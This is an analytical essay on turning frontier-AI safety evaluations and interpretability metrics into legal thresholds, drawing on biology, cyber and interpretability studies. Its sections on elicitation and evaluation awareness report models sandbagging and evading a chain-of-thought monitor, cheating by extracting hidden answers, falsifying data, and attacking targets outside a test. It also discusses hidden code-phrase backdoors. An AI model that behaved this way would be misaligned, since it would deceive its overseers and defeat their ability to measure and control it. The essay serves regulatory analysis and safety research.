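Each trigger needs a deadline and a rule for whether the model can stay available while the developer rewrites its argument. If it can, the developer benefits from delay. If permission lapses until a reviewer accepts the new version, the developer has good reason to hurry but also a reason not to report the problem, so a statute with this rule would need a separate penalty for concealing a defeater.

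## Tests of dangerous capability and behaviour

Letting a novice try to make a biological weapon to see whether a model helps would be too dangerous, so developers test something safer and easier to measure, and infer from the results whether the model would help. If a statute attaches consequences to those results, a mistaken inference could let a dangerous model pass or make a harmless one fail.

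### From a feared harm to a finding

OpenAI's biology tests for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, illustrate the whole chain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) starts from a threat model, an account of who might cause the harm and what currently stops them. At the level OpenAI calls High, the concern is a novice who wants to create a known biological threat. OpenAI hypothesizes that one of the main obstacles is laboratory skill, especially the knowledge that scientists acquire only by doing experiments. If novices instead fail because they cannot obtain materials, even a perfect test of laboratory knowledge would measure the wrong thing.

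OpenAI then chose four written tests as its proxy tasks. One has 322 virology problems, some with images, and the model gets credit for a problem only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. In another, the model must identify what went wrong in failed experiments based on 52 unpublished procedures that scientists used in their laboratories.

The third step is elicitation. OpenAI tried various prompts and supporting software, but it treats the scores as a lower bound because further prompting or fine-tuning might bring out more ability. Astra's safety training also makes it decline some questions about dangerous biology, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model knows the answer. OpenAI therefore also calculated scores that count every refusal as a correct answer.

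| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Finally, a decision rule turns the scores into a finding. Three of the four thresholds are set at the estimated score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and the fourth at the score that experts' most common answers would earn. Astra exceeded two thresholds on its raw scores and three after the adjustment. OpenAI made a judgement to treat the model as High as a precaution, and added that laboratory studies might change the conclusion. A rule requiring a model to exceed all four thresholds would have put Astra below High on the same evidence.

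Experts are also an imperfect guide to how much a model helps novices, because they can spot and ignore a wrong answer that a novice may spend a week following.

For the next level, Critical, OpenAI asks whether a model could help experts create new kinds of threat, or could complete the whole process without human intervention. In one proxy task, the model predicts how small changes affect a human protein, after seeing measurements for about half of the changes. Astra's best score was 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. This task is more constrained than designing something new, so a low score is some evidence that the model could not manage the harder task, while a high score would be much weaker evidence that it could. Legislators who want evidence that a model lacks an ability should therefore prefer proxies that are easier than the feared act. The threshold is less well justified than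 the choice of task. OpenAI says it was difficult to set, and arrived at a preliminary figure through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

### The trial of novices in a laboratory

The weakest inference in a biological safety case is from written answers to practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this inference directly. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either leading AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked by themselves in an equipped laboratory, with safety training but no technical instruction. Their tasks together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence, and the AI models' safety classifiers were off.

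Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The people with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, including cell culture, where 68.8 per cent succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without it. Hong and colleagues later fitted a statistical model to all the tasks together and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

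A regulator could not conclude from the first result that AI is no help, because the trial was too small for such a difficult sequence. The researchers had assumed that 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group would finish. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A rough calculation suggests that it would have needed at least 250 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate.

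Suppose that a statute defined material help as at least doubling a novice's chance of success, as in the earlier bioweapon case. The interval from 0.74 to 2.62 includes both no effect and a doubling, so a developer that had to prove its model fell short of a doubling would fail, and so would a government that had to prove the model helped at all. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which roughly fits the published figures, there is about a 13 per cent chance that the true effect is a doubling or more. Legislators would have to decide whether that chance is low enough, because more laboratory work could narrow the interval but could not determine how much risk is acceptable.

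The trial may underestimate the danger. Forty per cent of the people with AI never gave a model an image, although a photograph of a failing culture is an obvious thing to ask about. The models also often supplied wrong DNA sequences, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes. But the trial may also overestimate the danger, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and most of the materials, and let people attempt the steps separately. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

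The trial also exposed an error in the threat model. Experts had expected beginners to find cell culture hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it. DNA assembly and virus production were much harder than expected. A written test based on the experts' expectations would have focused on the wrong obstacle.

Laboratory trials are too slow to repeat for every release. The participants used models from mid-2025, more than a year older than Astra. A workable rule might require a large trial every year or two, with quicker tests in between to show whether a new model is much better at the steps where participants got stuck.

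### How the method changes the score

Scores on biology tests are hard to connect to harm, and scores on software tests can themselves depend heavily on choices that look technical.

METR measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

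| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

If a law set a limit of 40 hours, Sol would pass under the first method, METR's usual one, and fail under the other two. METR does not consider any of the figures robust. Cheating does not prove that a model could or could not have done the task honestly, but it is evidence about the model's behaviour that a single capability figure would not show.

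METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is reasonable, but it is weaker support than METR had for an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a measured time horizon of between 75 and 350 minutes. An argument from the trend will also fail if capabilities jump suddenly, which is the case that matters most to a regulator.

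Testers also choose the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. It does not measure a dangerous ability, but it isolates the effect of the harness unusually well. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with a standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and 99.9 per cent with one that preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Astra still scored 96.7 per cent in the second harness with its reasoning setting at "none".

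Press reports compared the 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in the standard harness, but the fair comparison was 62.7 per cent with 7.8 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own coverage made this mistake.

ARC Prize now reports both results because a common harness lets readers compare developers, while the developer's own harness comes closer to what customers get. For a dangerous ability, the result from the developer's own harness is more important, because an attacker will use whatever works best.

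A test can also contain mistakes. SWE-bench Pro asks models to make changes to real software projects, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of its 731 public tasks are broken. Investigator agents working with a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by software engineers found 249. The automatic checks for some tasks reject correct solutions because they require details missing from the instructions, while others let incomplete work pass.

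These faults do not simply cancel out. Leading models now pass 80.3 per cent of the public tasks. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, sound tasks can account for at most 70 percentage points of that score, so models must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Nobody can tell from the score how many of those passes represent real ability. OpenAI uses such results in its safety decisions. As recently as February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for an older test that had become contaminated, meaning that models may have seen the problems or answers in training. OpenAI has since withdrawn the recommendation.

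### Ability that the test does not bring out

Under-elicitation often has a mundane cause. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games, partly because the harness deleted its reasoning after every move, so it had to work out each game afresh. As the record grew, the model also lost access to its earliest moves. With both problems fixed, it scored 38.3 per cent. If the games had tested a dangerous ability with a limit of 30 per cent, the original settings would have let the model pass.

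OpenAI noticed the mistake because the low scores looked odd for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics, and because it wanted higher scores. A developer has much less reason to investigate a low score on a test of bomb-making, so a regulator cannot rely on commercial motives to correct this kind of mistake.

Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, is harder to deal with. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, which had 400 multiple-choice questions with three attempts at each. Its accuracy fell from 84.8 per cent to 68.9 per cent. A monitor then read Astra's chain of thought for signs that it was getting questions wrong on purpose. When OpenAI also instructed Astra to evade detection, the monitor caught fewer than 11 per cent of cases. When GPT-5.6 Sol received the same instructions, the monitor caught nearly all cases.

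Any limit between 69 and 84 per cent would have turned Astra's failure into a pass. The experiment measured what Astra can do when told to, and is not evidence that it holds back of its own accord. But OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging. A developer therefore could not rely on a chain of thought that shows no sign of sandbagging to prove that its tests had brought out a model's full ability. It would need other evidence, such as results from fine-tuning the model on correct answers or inspecting its internals.

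### Behaviour when the model recognises a test

Tests of behaviour have a further weakness, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported on training meant to stop models from acting covertly, for example by secretly breaking rules or deliberately underperforming. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the researchers also found that awareness of being tested reduced covert behaviour, so they could not say how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

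Such suspicions appear more often in samples from newer models. Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra for deception and sabotage in six artificial settings. OpenAI reports that at the highest reasoning effort, 50.6 per cent of the samples contained an explicit remark that the model was being evaluated. At the next level down, the figure was 41.1 per cent, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo declined to treat low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model showed high awareness of being evaluated and Apollo had only three days for testing.

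Anthropic has also encountered this problem, finding significantly more spoken awareness of evaluation in Claude Sonnet 5 than in its earlier models. When its researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to that awareness in another model, some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic interpreted this result cautiously, because noticing something artificial may be part of how the model recognises malicious requests in real use.

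Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. UK AISI gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which somebody appeared to have left the internet connected by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for instance by trying to plant malicious code in other people's software. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in two of 500 runs. Astra often considered whether the setting was a simulation, and the institute does not yet know whether it would have attacked a target it believed to be real.

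OpenAI tested for a similar tendency by hiding an easier but forbidden target beside some of the hardest hacking problems. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked that target in 55.4 per cent of runs at maximum effort, and Astra never did. A regulator might conclude from this test alone that Astra respects boundaries, and might conclude the opposite from UK AISI's. The results probably differ because the tests used different settings, so a statute should never accept one behavioural test as proof.

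More realistic tests help to some extent. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its employees' work with its coding agent and let Astra take the last turn. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times, compared with 73 for Sol, and the gap remained when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had voiced suspicion that it was being tested. Astra still voiced such suspicion in 9.6 per cent of the tasks, against 2.8 per cent for Sol. OpenAI can also exclude only the tasks in which a model writes its suspicion down. If models learned not to do so, the measured rate of awareness would fall and the test would appear to have improved.

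### Astra's cyber finding

Developers already have to draw conclusions from this kind of evidence. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. The definition does not specify how many systems count as "many".

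OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests that led the company to declare, on 1 September, that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it also found and used two unreported flaws. Experts then watched it assemble a complete attack on a hardened browser and run commands on the host computer.

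This finding is much firmer than the one in biology. A single successful attack proves that a model can carry one out, provided nobody helped it, but however many attempts fail, a better prompt might have succeeded. Proving that a model lacks a dangerous ability, as a duty to demonstrate safety requires of developers, is generally harder than proving that it has one.

Despite the finding, OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, the date of its *Safety overview* (2026). It judged that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk, and it restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. A statute could use the same threshold to require stronger safeguards, as OpenAI does, or to impose an outright ban, so drafters need to say which they intend.

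### When a danger cannot be ruled out

When OpenAI made the first of its two announcements, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and extended its monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent. If it had waited for proof, that work could have continued under the old controls for the 25 days between the announcements. This is a strong argument for attaching legal consequences to a finding that a developer cannot rule out a danger.

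An obvious objection to requiring developers to rule out a dangerous capability is that they can never do so completely. OpenAI describes its evaluations as lower bounds on ability, and a better method of elicitation may always exist. If a statute treated every remaining doubt as failure, no frontier model could pass, and the law would in effect be a ban. Honest developers would also suffer most, because those who reported their doubts would lose permission while less candid ones kept it.

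A statute could reduce this problem by defining the phrase. Suppose a model crosses the danger threshold if it would complete 50 per cent of a class of tasks, and it completes 66 of a sample of 150. Its score is 44 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 36 to 52 per cent. Since the interval includes 50 per cent, the developer cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold. If the model completed 264 of 600 tasks, the score would be the same, but the interval would run from about 40 to 48 per cent and the developer could rule it out.

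Under this definition, careful testing benefits the developer. If the law instead treated a lack of evidence as a pass, the developer would do better with a small, uninformative test. However, a larger sample reduces only the error due to chance, not errors from poor elicitation, sandbagging or a badly chosen proxy. The law would have to address those through minimum requirements for the test and a safety margin like the one in the EU Code.

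If a developer cannot rule out that a model has reached a higher level of dangerous capability, the law should normally require the safeguards for that level at once and set a deadline for better tests. It should block release only if the developer cannot show that those safeguards work. OpenAI did something close to this with Astra, but it set the threshold itself, ran most of the tests and decided when the safeguards were good enough.

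### What a testing standard would have to contain

The EU Code's appendix on evaluations calls for results that are valid both for the test and for the model's real use, and that others can reproduce. Elicitation has to be at least state of the art, match what people misusing the model could achieve, and limit the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by sandbagging. But the Code leaves sample sizes, confidence levels and pass marks to developers. In the United States, guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is voluntary and sets no pass mark.

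A binding standard could be more specific about elicitation. It could require developers to test a version of the model that does not refuse, to fine-tune it for the task, and to give it the tools and harness that customers will have. The legal finding would then depend on the highest credible score. Trying several set-ups need not cost much by industry standards. ARC Prize's runs of Astra cost about $17,000 to $50,000 each.

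Some tasks would have to stay secret, since a developer can train on anything public, even by accident. OpenAI's tests using 20 recent browser flaws and its unpublished laboratory data show ways to do this, but a developer that builds and holds the tasks itself could still train on them deliberately in order to pass. The regulator or an independent evaluator should hold at least part of the set and replace it regularly.

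Developers should also report the uncertainty in each score. On OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test, Astra's adjusted score of 90 per cent is equivalent to 54 correct answers out of 60. The 95 per cent interval is about 80 to 95 per cent, so its lower end is at the threshold. Where a result depends on a debatable choice, such as METR's treatment of cheating, the report should include the score under each option.

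Scoring rules have to be set before anyone sees the results. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure before the trial began. After it ended, but before learning which participants had used AI, they cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure because of limits in the experiment. A regulator could accept such a change if the developer recorded it and the reason for it at the time.

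Important results also need replication by a second team, preferably using a different way to measure the same ability. Judging by their totals, the two reviews of SWE-bench Pro disagreed about at least 49 tasks, and OpenAI and UK AISI reported very different findings on how well Astra stayed within boundaries. What a second team can find will depend largely on how much access it gets.

Developers reasonably replace a test once it is saturated, meaning that models score too highly for it to distinguish between them. But on a test of dangerous ability, a very high score is itself a warning. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four High-level biology tests, and Astra exceeded the threshold on both. Without them, Astra would be over the threshold on one test out of two instead of three out of four, although the model would not have changed. A statute should let a developer retire a saturated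 test only if the finding it supported stays in force until a harder test gives good reason to reverse it.

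## Measures of how much of a model is understood

Behavioural tests are much less useful once a model can recognise them, which is a good reason to want evidence from inside the model as well. But a law requiring that a model be understood would have to specify how much understanding is enough, and regulators would need a way to measure it.

### Interpretability in frontier-AI law

No law in force or pending bill on frontier models appears to set a minimum level of understanding of a model's internals. The EU Code lets developers set their own pass marks for this, as it does for other matters. Section 4(a) of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. Congress, lists what a safety framework must cover, including capability thresholds, cybersecurity and internal governance, but not interpretability. The bill's definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer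 to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but the bill does not require developers to examine the model's internals for signs of such deception.

The bill's regulations could still introduce an interpretability measure. The Under Secretary, advised by expert panels on particular risks, would have to find every element of a prospective verifier's plan adequate, including its proposed metrics.

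A model bill from 2024 came somewhat closer. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, wrote the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act for Congress to adopt. Thezvi reviewed it section by section in *RTFB*. Developers of "high-concern" systems would have needed separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the weights and deployment. Officials scoring an application to train a model would have considered how far the developer had "a theory predicting" the growth of its capabilities, and what the developer would do if the predictions failed. For the most dangerous class of systems, a new agency would have considered whether the architecture was fundamentally safe and whether the developer had mathematical proofs that the system was robustly aligned. Thezvi answered no to both questions, unless research on provable safety or a new architecture changed that.

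The clause about a theory concerns capabilities, and a developer could satisfy much of it without looking inside the model. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss by extrapolating from the losses of smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, a method that doesn't require understanding how the model works.

Thezvi complained that the draft left most of its criteria to the agency. The considerations he lists include no measure of how much of a model is understood. The group's later version, described in the Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025), would base permits on independent private audits.

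The argument for an interpretability clause is that not understanding a model is itself a hazard. *Affirmative safety* (2024) cites an international risk-management standard that treats a poorly understood part of a system as a source of risk. It adds that understanding matters most for events that are rare, hard to predict and extremely harmful, and tests provide the least evidence about such events. To turn this argument into a legal limit, drafters would need a number that rises as people understand more of the model, and researchers have proposed several.

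### Sparse autoencoders and recovered loss

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. A single number rarely stands for one idea, because the model represents more concepts than the list has entries. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite the list in a more readable form. Its encoder turns the activations into a much longer list of "latents", almost all of them zero, and its decoder approximately rebuilds the original activations from the few that are not zero. Since only a few latents can be active at once, each tends to specialise, and a person can try to label it by reading the passages that activate it.

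*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents, trained on GPT-4's activations. The encoder computes the latents z = TopK(W₁(x − b)), where x is the list of activations and TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. The decoder computes x̂ = W₂z + b. Training adjusts W₁, W₂ and b to make x̂ as close to x as possible.

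Researchers score an autoencoder by measuring the model's loss on the same text with the model's original activations, with the autoencoder's reconstruction in their place, and with the activations removed, usually by setting them to zero.

Fraction of loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_reconstructed) / (L_ablated − L_original)

If the loss is 12.0 with the activations removed, 2.3 with the reconstruction and 2.0 for the original model, the fraction is 9.7 divided by 10.0, or 97 per cent. Removing the activations damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison, so this figure does not show that the autoencoder captures 97 per cent of what the model is doing at that layer. If replacing the activations with their average, which does less damage, gives a loss of 4.0, the fraction for the same reconstruction is 1.7 divided by 2.0, or 85 per cent.

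| Loss with the reconstruction | Score if activations are set to zero (loss 12.0) | Score if activations are set to their average (loss 4.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 97% | 85% |
| 3.0 | 90% | 50% |

The remaining 0.3 can also matter a great deal, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If 1.0 of the original model's loss of 2.0 is avoidable, and that part shrinks by 11 per cent with each tenfold increase in compute, as in the earlier forecasting example, a model trained with about 180 times less compute would be expected to have a loss of 2.3.

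The same contrast appears in GPT-4. The autoencoder recovered 98.2 per cent of the loss by the usual formula, but when its reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute. Gao and colleagues consider the compute comparison the more natural measure.

It would also be a better unit for a statute, because it needs no baseline and regulators already count operations. But if a model trained with 10²⁷ operations scored 10 per cent, the reconstructed model would predict text about as well as one trained with 10²⁶. The part that the autoencoder failed to capture could then include the abilities that the model's predecessor lacked, which would concern a regulator most.

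A developer could raise either score without anyone understanding more of the model. Larger autoencoders reconstruct activations better, and Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide one could reconstruct them perfectly with a single active latent while revealing no structure. Someone also has to interpret the latents, and one person spending a minute on each of 16 million latents would need about 133 working years.

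Language models can write the labels, but someone then has to score them. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automatic scoring method gave a high score to the explanation that the latent responds to "stop". If a sample contained "stop" 1,000 times, 50 of them in those two phrases, this explanation would predict all 50 activations, but only 5 per cent of its predictions would be correct. The same mistake could hide something dangerous. If a latent responded to requests for help with a weapon only when they contained a code word, a label that omitted the code word would miss the most important fact about the latent.

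The GPT-4 score also comes from only one layer, five-sixths of the way through the network, and from passages of 64 tokens (words or parts of words). It does not show how well the method would work on an agent's activations several hours into a task.

SAEBench (Karvonen et al., 2025) scores autoencoders on eight measures, including how well they separate one concept from another. It found that better scores on the usual measures, such as recovered loss, did not reliably make autoencoders more useful in practice. A law that set a minimum for recovered loss would therefore reward progress only loosely connected to the law's purpose.

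### Circuits

A circuit is the part of a network that performs a particular job. Researchers often study how a model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the next word should be "Mary". They look for the smallest set of components and connections that accounts for this answer.

To test a proposed circuit, they run the model on the sentence but replace everything outside the circuit with the values it takes for a different, counterfactual sentence, for instance one with other names. If the circuit does the work, the model should still answer "Mary". Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, define the faithfulness of a circuit C in a network N as

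f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the gap between the model's scores for the two competing answers, and ∅ is the empty circuit, the network with every component replaced. If the gap is 4.0 for the whole model, 0.5 for the empty circuit and 3.3 for the proposed circuit, faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.80.

Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the circuit omits components that make the correct answer less likely. Researchers who want to know what makes a model good at a task may count this as a success. For safety it is an error, because the omitted components also affect the model's behaviour. Mueller and colleagues therefore report two scores, one for how well the circuit performs the task and one for how far its behaviour is from the full model's.

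The whole network always has a faithfulness of exactly 1, so the measure is useful only with a limit on circuit size. A circuit is minimal if each component in it makes a difference. It is complete if it includes everything the model uses for the task, including backups. In GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, some components copy the right name into the answer mainly when the usual ones have been disabled. A circuit without these backups can be faithful in ordinary runs but incomplete. Researchers can detect the omission by disabling the same components in the circuit and in the whole model. If the circuit then fails at the task but the model still succeeds, the circuit lacks a backup. An engineer who relied on that circuit to switch off a dangerous behaviour might disable the main mechanism and leave the backup working.

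MIB combines size and faithfulness. It has each method produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the network's connections to all of them, and plots faithfulness against size. Its distance score is the area between this curve and a line at 1, so zero is perfect. For Llama-3.1 8B, the largest of the four models tested for the leaderboards, the best methods scored as follows:

| Task | Best distance score | Random circuits |
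|---|---|---|
| Two-digit arithmetic | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Completing a sentence with the right name | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Multiple choice about an object's colour | 0.09 | 0.74 |
| School science, easier questions | 0.11 | 0.74 |
| School science, harder questions | 0.18 | 0.74 |

The methods clearly find something real, but their scores get worse as the tasks become more like ordinary use. A good score can also overstate how much is understood. Suppose no circuit with 10 per cent or less of the connections had any faithfulness, and every circuit with 20 per cent or more was perfectly faithful. The distance score would be about 0.15, better than the best result on the harder science questions. But narrowing a behaviour down to a fifth of a network with eight billion weights is not enough to claim to understand it.

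MIB also includes a small model that researchers trained to use a known circuit, so a method's results can be checked against the correct answer, which nobody has for a frontier model. The best method scored a real connection higher than an irrelevant one about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The methods have improved since. The *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), from a competition based on MIB, report gains from combining several methods and from discarding components whose measured effect is unstable. Researchers have also studied models with more than eight billion weights. In 2025 Anthropic traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its commercial models, and reported that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. "Satisfying insight" would be hard to use as a unit in a law, but the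 figure is a candid estimate of coverage from a leading laboratory.

### What the parts compute

Knowing which components matter does not explain what they compute. To test an explanation of what they compute, researchers write it as a small program and check whether interfering with the network has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the program.

MIB's program for two-digit addition carries the one. For 17 + 25, the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. If researchers replace that carry with the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, the program gives 32. They then replace the model's activations that supposedly hold the carry with those from 30 + 47 and check whether the model also gives 32. The score is the proportion of swaps for which the program and the model give the same answer.

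In Llama-3.1 8B, the best score for the carry in any layer was 65 per cent. The model answers 96 per cent of the addition questions correctly, so either it does not add by carrying the one or the method cannot find where it stores the carry, and the score does not show which. Sparse autoencoders did no better in these tests than the raw activations they are supposed to clarify. When researchers looked for where Llama stores the position of the correct answer in a science question, the autoencoder's features scored 67 per cent at best and the raw activations 82 per cent.

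Causal scrubbing, which the non-profit Redwood Research introduced in 2022, takes this approach further. An explanation implies that certain differences between inputs should not matter to a component. If a component supposedly registers only whether a sentence is a question, its activation for "Is it raining?" should be interchangeable with its activation for "Who won the match?" Researchers make all the swaps the explanation permits, at random, and measure how much of the model's performance remains. If the model's loss is normally 2.0, rises to 2.6 after the swaps, and would be 5.0 if the outputs came from unrelated inputs, the explanation preserves 2.4 of the 3.0 gap between 2.0 and 5.0, or 80 per cent.

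An explanation that omits something important will usually permit a damaging swap and score lower. But someone could claim that every detail of every input matters to every component, which permits no swaps and scores 100 per cent although it explains nothing. Errors can also cancel out if one permitted swap pushes the answer up and another pushes it down.

### Compact proofs

Judging explanations of a model by the proofs they support can favor those that are both short and accurate. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Gross and colleagues, developed this idea on tiny models trained to pick the largest of several numbers. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general form. Researchers write a verifier, a program that takes the model's weights and an explanation and calculates a guaranteed minimum for the model's accuracy.

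Suppose the model receives four numbers between 0 and 63. Without an explanation, a verifier has to run all 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. This gives the exact accuracy but takes a lot of computation and provides no understanding of the model. Now suppose the explanation is that the model gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. The verifier could check that attention favours the larger number in each of the 64² = 4,096 pairs, and that copying works for each of the 64 numbers, which takes only a few thousand checks. The guaranteed accuracy will be lower, perhaps 90 per cent for a model that is actually 99.9 per cent accurate, because the verifier has to assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out.

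Researchers can therefore measure an explanation by how many operations the proof takes and how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the model's actual accuracy. A wrong explanation gives a poor guarantee, and one that amounts to testing every input gives a long proof. Testing every input is infeasible for a language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different inputs of just ten tokens.

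Formal proof is the most rigorous of the measures, but it has worked only on very small models. Gross and colleagues studied single-layer transformers and found that a key obstacle is the way small, unstructured errors add up. Suppose 100 components each add an unexplained error of up to 0.1 to the model's score for an answer, and the correct answer leads by 3. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, so their total will usually be below 1 and the model will answer correctly. A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which none of them cancel. The total could then reach 10, which is more than the lead of 3, so the guarantee fails. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for estimates of typical behavior, but a regulator worried about rare disasters would then lose the main advantage of a proof.

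Later researchers obtained useful guarantees for models that do modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) and related operations, and found that more detailed explanations gave better guarantees. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the bottleneck for larger models is that people have had to write the proofs by hand. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents an automated procedure for a related task, finding circuits with provable guarantees.

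Even a compact proof for a frontier model would need a precise statement of the property being proved. "Outputs the largest number" is easy to define, but no one has formally defined "does not help build a weapon" or "does not deceive its operators". The guarantee also concerns average accuracy over a chosen set of inputs, so a proof that a model behaves properly at least 99.9 per cent of the time would still allow it to misbehave once in every thousand requests.

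### Scores as legal thresholds

If any of these scores decided whether a company could release a model, people would have strong reasons to question what the score means. They could point out that different explanations can fit the same behaviour equally well. Suppose a model refuses every request for help with a weapon in a regulator's reference set. It may refuse because it represents the request as harmful, or because it recognises the wording of a safety test. If every harmful request in the set is worded like a test, both explanations predict the results perfectly and could score 100 per cent, although only the first gives any reason to expect the model to refuse in ordinary use.

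Interventions can separate the two explanations, but only if somebody thinks of the second one and designs a swap to test it. Even then, they cannot always decide between them, because a network may contain two mechanisms that each produce the behaviour alone, and a circuit built around either one would look faithful. The translation step, where researchers map activations onto the variables of their program, can also mislead. Entrants in the BlackboxNLP competition improved their scores substantially by using more flexible, non-linear translations, perhaps because models store concepts in complicated ways. But a very flexible translation can also supply part of the computation and so make a false explanation appear to fit. One possible control is to run the same procedure on an untrained network, which should score badly.

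Average scores are poorly suited to detecting mechanisms that rarely activate. Suppose a code phrase activates a hidden mechanism in a model, and the phrase occurs in one request in ten million. A random sample of a million requests has about a 10 per cent chance of containing the phrase. Even if it does, an explanation that misses the mechanism entirely loses only about one millionth of its score. The pass mark would have to be almost 100 per cent to catch the omission, and no real explanation of a large model scores that high. Researchers can test a tool more directly by planting such mechanisms in models and checking whether the tool finds them.

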